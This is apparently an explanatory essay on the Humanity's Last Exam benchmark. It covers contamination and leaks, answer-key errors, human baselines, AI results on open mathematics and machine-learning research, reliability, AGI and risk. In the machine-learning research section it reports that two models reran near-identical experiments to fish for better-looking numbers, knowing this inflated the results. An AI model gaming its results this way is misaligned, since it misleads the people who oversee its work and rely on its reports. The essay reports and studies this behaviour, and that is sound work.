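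Keeping the answers off the web has proved difficult. Users must request access to the questions on Hugging Face, but people who had access uploaded open copies. Some of these people also removed the canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers find the exam in their training data and delete it. Han and colleagues asked for several copies to be taken down.

Developers can block known sites, but an agent may learn something useful from the search results before it opens a page. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of leak: search results whose addresses reveal the name of the test or a question's identifier, pages that give away context about the question, and pages that contain the answer. A single attempt can involve all three. A blocklist that stops pages containing the answer may still let through the other two kinds.

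Han and colleagues therefore recommend filtering sites, searching the retrieved text for exact questions, and having people or models read the agents' transcripts. Developers should also publish their precautions. Zoom AI puts a badge on its leaderboard beside agents whose developers mention some form of filtering. The badge is weak assurance, since the filtering may have applied only to an earlier version of the agent. On FrontierCode, a programming test, Artificial Analysis scans the transcripts and gives zero to any attempt that looked up the solution. It avoids the problem on HLE-Diamond by giving models no tools.

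### Answers learned in training

Turning off search does not prevent inflated scores if a model saw the questions during training. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that models given four tries could answer, without searching, up to 44.5% of the questions in existing tests that were supposed to require a search. The models may have learned the facts from ordinary pages rather than from the tests, but either way an old test gradually stops measuring what it was built to measure.

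The HLE makers list models released after the exam separately in their results, because the developers could have had access to the questions. That opportunity evidently did not guarantee a good score, since Claude 4 Sonnet came out months after the exam and scored 7.8%, slightly below o1.

The wrong answers in the official key provide a better check for memorization, because a model that had memorized the exam would reproduce them. The seven models in the *HLE-Verified* table scored at most 20% on the edited questions in their original form, and 43% to 52% after the repairs. They were mostly giving answers that were wrong under the old key but that experts later accepted, which would be unlikely if they had memorized the exam wholesale. The check could miss a model that had memorized a small part of the exam, and it covers only models available by early 2026.

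Scores on the held-out set would be a more direct test. The makers have now built a second private set from thousands of late submissions and plan to use it in future evaluations.

However, *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found that private tests saturate about as fast as public ones. If leaks caused most of the rise in scores, private tests should take longer to saturate, so this finding makes that explanation less likely. But it is about tests in general and can't rule out that leaks inflated a particular HLE score.

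### How much of the rise the distortions explain

The best score rose by 66 points, from o1's 8.0% at the exam's release to Fable 5.2's 74.2% in November 2026. Wrong answers in the key explain none of this rise, because they were there from the start and lower the score of a model that hasn't seen the key. They make the improvement look smaller than it was. If they cap the score at 84.6%, the share of correctly keyed questions that the best model could answer rose by 78 points, from about 9.5% to 87.7%.

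Leaks on the web raise scores, but the measured effects range from half a point to 6.4 points, at most a tenth of the rise. Leaks cannot affect models without search, and the best score without tools still rose 51 points, from 8.0% to 59.0%, by June 2026.

Only leaks in training could have inflated that gain substantially. The comparison with repaired answer keys is evidence against this for models that scored up to about 40%, which covers roughly the first 32 of the 51 points. Nobody has published the same comparison for the models that added the other 19 points. Alibaba's edited questions are public, so a tester could make the comparison for Fable 5.2 now. A high score on the original, faulty versions would be strong evidence that the model had learned the answer key.

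## What a high score says about research ability, AGI and risk

Suppose that a model reaches the ceiling without having seen the answers. To conclude that it could do research, one would have to accept three claims:

1. The questions require expertise.
2. The model reasoned its way to the answers and did not only recall facts.
3. The same ability works on open-ended problems, for which nobody has written an answer key.

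HLE's makers argue that a high score shows expertise and, at least in mathematics, reasoning. They do not claim that these abilities carry over to open-ended work, and most of the useful evidence on that comes from other tests.

### Trivia, traps and reasoning

The makers' own rules partly support the complaint that many of the questions are trivia or traps. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* says that questions typically need graduate-level expertise or test "knowledge of highly specific topics", and its examples of such topics include trivia and local customs. The hummingbird question fits that description. Some questions are also traps, such as the one on speculative decoding, where the textbook answer is marked wrong.

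Neither complaint applies much to the better mathematics questions. One published sample defines an unusual kind of map between two structures built from symmetric groups. The solver has to count the maps using that definition, so remembering facts about symmetric groups will not be enough.

Reasoning is harder to tell from recall in other subjects. One chemistry sample question shows a chain molecule folding into a form of endiandric acid B, and the solver has to name the type of each of the three reaction steps. A chemist can work this out by counting electrons and applying the standard rules for ring-forming reactions. A model could do the same, or it could recall the published synthesis. Both routes lead to the same short answer, which is all the automatic marker checks.

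The exam's makers grouped responses by length and found that accuracy rose with each doubling in the number of reasoning tokens (the fragments of text a model writes while working), up to about 16,000 tokens, and then fell. The rise is some evidence of reasoning, since pure recall should not need thousands of words. The makers take the fall as a sign that a larger reasoning budget does not always help, but accuracy may also fall because models write most on the questions they cannot solve.

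### "Expert-level" without a human score

The results table from HLE's makers gives scores only for models. Bronsdon (2025), in *Why AI Still Score Low on Humanity's Last Exam*, nevertheless puts graduate students at nearly 90%, and *ReThinker* (2026) puts human experts above 90% on average. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, more accurately says that the makers identified a gap between models and the expert frontier but did not measure an overall human score.

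The 90% figure is also implausible because errors in the answer key limit scores to about 85%, for people and models alike. The closest thing to a human trial was the students' audit of the answer key, but the makers did not use it to score the students.

A human baseline would depend heavily on who sat the exam. Tung Nguyen of Texas A&M University wrote 73 of the public questions, the second most of any contributor, according to Texas A&M University's *Don't Panic*. That is 2.9% of the exam. HLE covers over a hundred subjects. If each had the same number of questions, a specialist who answered everything in one subject correctly and guessed at the multiple-choice questions in the rest would score about 6%. A mathematician might do better, since mathematics is by far the largest subject. Even so, o1's score of 8.0% in January 2025 may already have been higher than most professors could get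 alone.

"Expert-level" therefore has to mean the level of a different specialist on each question. A model that scores 74.2% has broader knowledge than any single person. Nobody has assembled a panel with one specialist for every subject, so it is unknown whether the model would beat one.

### The case that exams mislead about machines

Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney think a high score would show little about intelligence even if every question were sound. In *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026), they use the bar exam as an example. A person who passes it will probably make a competent lawyer, because the understanding needed to pass transfers to the job. A model that passes may still be unable to counsel a nervous client or use judgement in an ambiguous case.

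They also argue that human and machine intelligence differ in kind. People learn continuously from experience and have needs and goals, and their intelligence comes before language. In a language model, they write, "language is the intelligence". Finally, they argue that because developers train for the leaderboard, the rise from under 10% to 38.3% by January 2026 showed only that models had become better at the kinds of questions in the exam.

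The two sides are closer on AGI than this suggests. Riemer and Peter quote the makers' own statement that high accuracy alone would not suggest AGI. Phan and colleagues called HLE "far from the last benchmark for AI", and the *Nature* version expresses the hope that it will hasten a move to open-ended tests. Nguyen defends the exam on practical grounds, arguing that without accurate tests, policymakers and users may misjudge what AI can do.

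Given the bar-exam argument, we cannot assume that the human link between exam and job holds for a machine, though it may. To find out, we have to look at how models with known scores perform at other things. If the objection about leaderboards is right and models merely crammed, they should have improved on exam questions and not much elsewhere, but in mathematics that prediction proved wrong within the year.

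### Open problems in mathematics

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, resolved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem of all. The best reported HLE score at the time was 74.2%. AI models evidently did not need to saturate the exam to do important research, though the internal models may score higher than the released ones.

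*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI posed about 4,000 major open problems to its model and, on 6 October, published results on 372. Of these results, 63% were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases, so the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it attempted. OpenAI later withdrew three proofs and repaired 14. Each published result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model was mostly proving general statements.

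Models can settle questions nobody had answered while still missing a quarter of an exam whose answers people already know, partly because some of the answer keys are wrong and partly because exams and research reward different things. An exam gives a model one attempt at each question and averages the results. In research, 94 failures in a hundred matter little if the other six are proofs and somebody can tell which they are. Mathematicians can often do that by machine, and 42% of OpenAI's results came with a complete certificate from Lean, a proof-checking program.

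### Research on AI itself

Results are much weaker in machine learning. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The human method teaches a model from its own earlier mistakes. Neither of the tested models had seen the paper describing it, and each had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips and no internet access.

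GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% if you ignore how much its method slowed training. It seems to have achieved this by copying older methods. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments to get a better-looking number by chance, and their records show they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

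Fable 5 did worse than Sol despite its higher HLE score (64.5% with tools, against 58.0%). This result does not support the claim that the exam predicts research ability, though one task cannot establish that it doesn't. Newer models that already knew of the human method did not fully match it either, so a shortage of ideas was not the only obstacle. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) also found that agents could do the work without doing it well. They carried out all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the original authors rejected both results.

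The ease of checking results probably explains much of the difference from mathematics. Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it, whereas a training experiment is expensive and its result varies by chance, so a model can more easily draw wrong conclusions or mislead its supervisors. HLE's closed-ended questions also have answers that are easy to check, so a high score is better evidence about work of that kind than about research in general.

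These results will soon be out of date. The evaluation organisation METR measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this length doubles about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software tasks, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on harder tasks with checkable answers.

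### Reliability and ordinary work

HLE is also a poor guide to how reliably a model does simple things. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a paper from researchers at Google, tests this with 544 easy prompts in groups of four close variants. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture that have no steam. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When the researchers required consistent success across repeated tries and variants, the average fell to 85.8%.

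Most of that fall follows from simple arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, will be right four times in a row only 89% of the time. Its chance of completing a hundred steps without an error is about 5%, which is why a small error rate matters so much for agents working unattended. But the researchers also filtered this test for difficulty, keeping only prompts on which at least one of five models had failed at least once in four tries, so its scores understate how reliable models are on easy questions generally.

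Epoch AI has also tested models on its staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, judging the results by the standards it applies to human work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Work that meets two-thirds of its requirements may still need a person to finish it. In an earlier trial in February, AI failed every task that one Epoch researcher tried to hand over.

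Hong, Burnham and Bye offer reasons why models' benchmark scores are higher than their usefulness would suggest. Test makers often base difficulty on what earlier models could do rather than what people can do, they favour tasks that are easy to mark, and developers sometimes train for the test. All three reasons apply, or could apply, to HLE. Artificial Analysis has moved towards tests that resemble real work. Its current index has nine tests, including HLE-Diamond and seven others that cover knowledge work, coding and science.

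### Where academic knowledge fits in AGI

The *Nature* version of the HLE paper supports its caution about AGI by citing *A Definition of AGI* (2025), whose first author is Hendrycks. That paper defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides this standard into ten equally weighted abilities, which include general knowledge and mathematics but also storing new memories, understanding sound, and speed.

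HLE mainly tests knowledge and mathematics, at a level well above what the definition requires, since a well-educated adult could not answer most of the questions. Extra expertise in those areas cannot make up for weakness elsewhere. A model with a perfect score could still fall far short of the definition if it retained nothing from one week to the next. The conclusion is much the same under Wang's looser standard of a capable remote employee. Epoch's office tasks are closer to that standard than any exam is.

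### Risk

HLE has no questions on weapons of mass destruction, so it does not directly measure the knowledge that worries biosecurity experts most. Thresholds for dangerous ability can instead be based on what people could do with a model's help. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set the "High" level for biology at a model that could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. An exam score might prompt a company to investigate whether its model has reached that level, but finding out requires a different kind of experiment.

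*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which 153 novices worked in a real laboratory with or without help from AI models of mid-2025. The help made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. Laboratory work depends on manual skill and on noticing when something has gone wrong, and a model that knows the right procedure may not be able to provide either.

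The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from those models on beginners. With 153 people, it could have missed a modest effect, and it did not test how much AI helps trained biologists. The result also may not hold for later models. HLE scores have risen a great deal since mid-2025, but nobody knows how large a rise it takes to make a novice more capable in the lab, and only a new trial with current models could show that.

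### Speed as evidence

Another argument for taking HLE seriously is that its scores rose quickly. Phan and colleagues make a mild version of this argument, presenting the exam as a common reference point for discussing the course of AI development and its risks. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz draws much stronger conclusions from the pace of AI progress, though on wider evidence than HLE. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), he reports METR's finding that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before. METR gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times and attributes most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to AI research. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, less than a year away.

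HLE would be a poor way to detect such an acceleration. Its best score rose by about four points a month from the exam's release to October 2025, and by just over two points a month from then to November 2026. Judged by HLE alone, progress would seem to have slowed in the same period when METR found that it sped up. The early boost from search tools and the approaching ceiling probably explain much of the apparent slowdown. The rapid rise from under 10% is evidence that hard questions written by experts do not stay hard for AI for long, but changes in the speed of that rise are better evidence about the exam than about AI.
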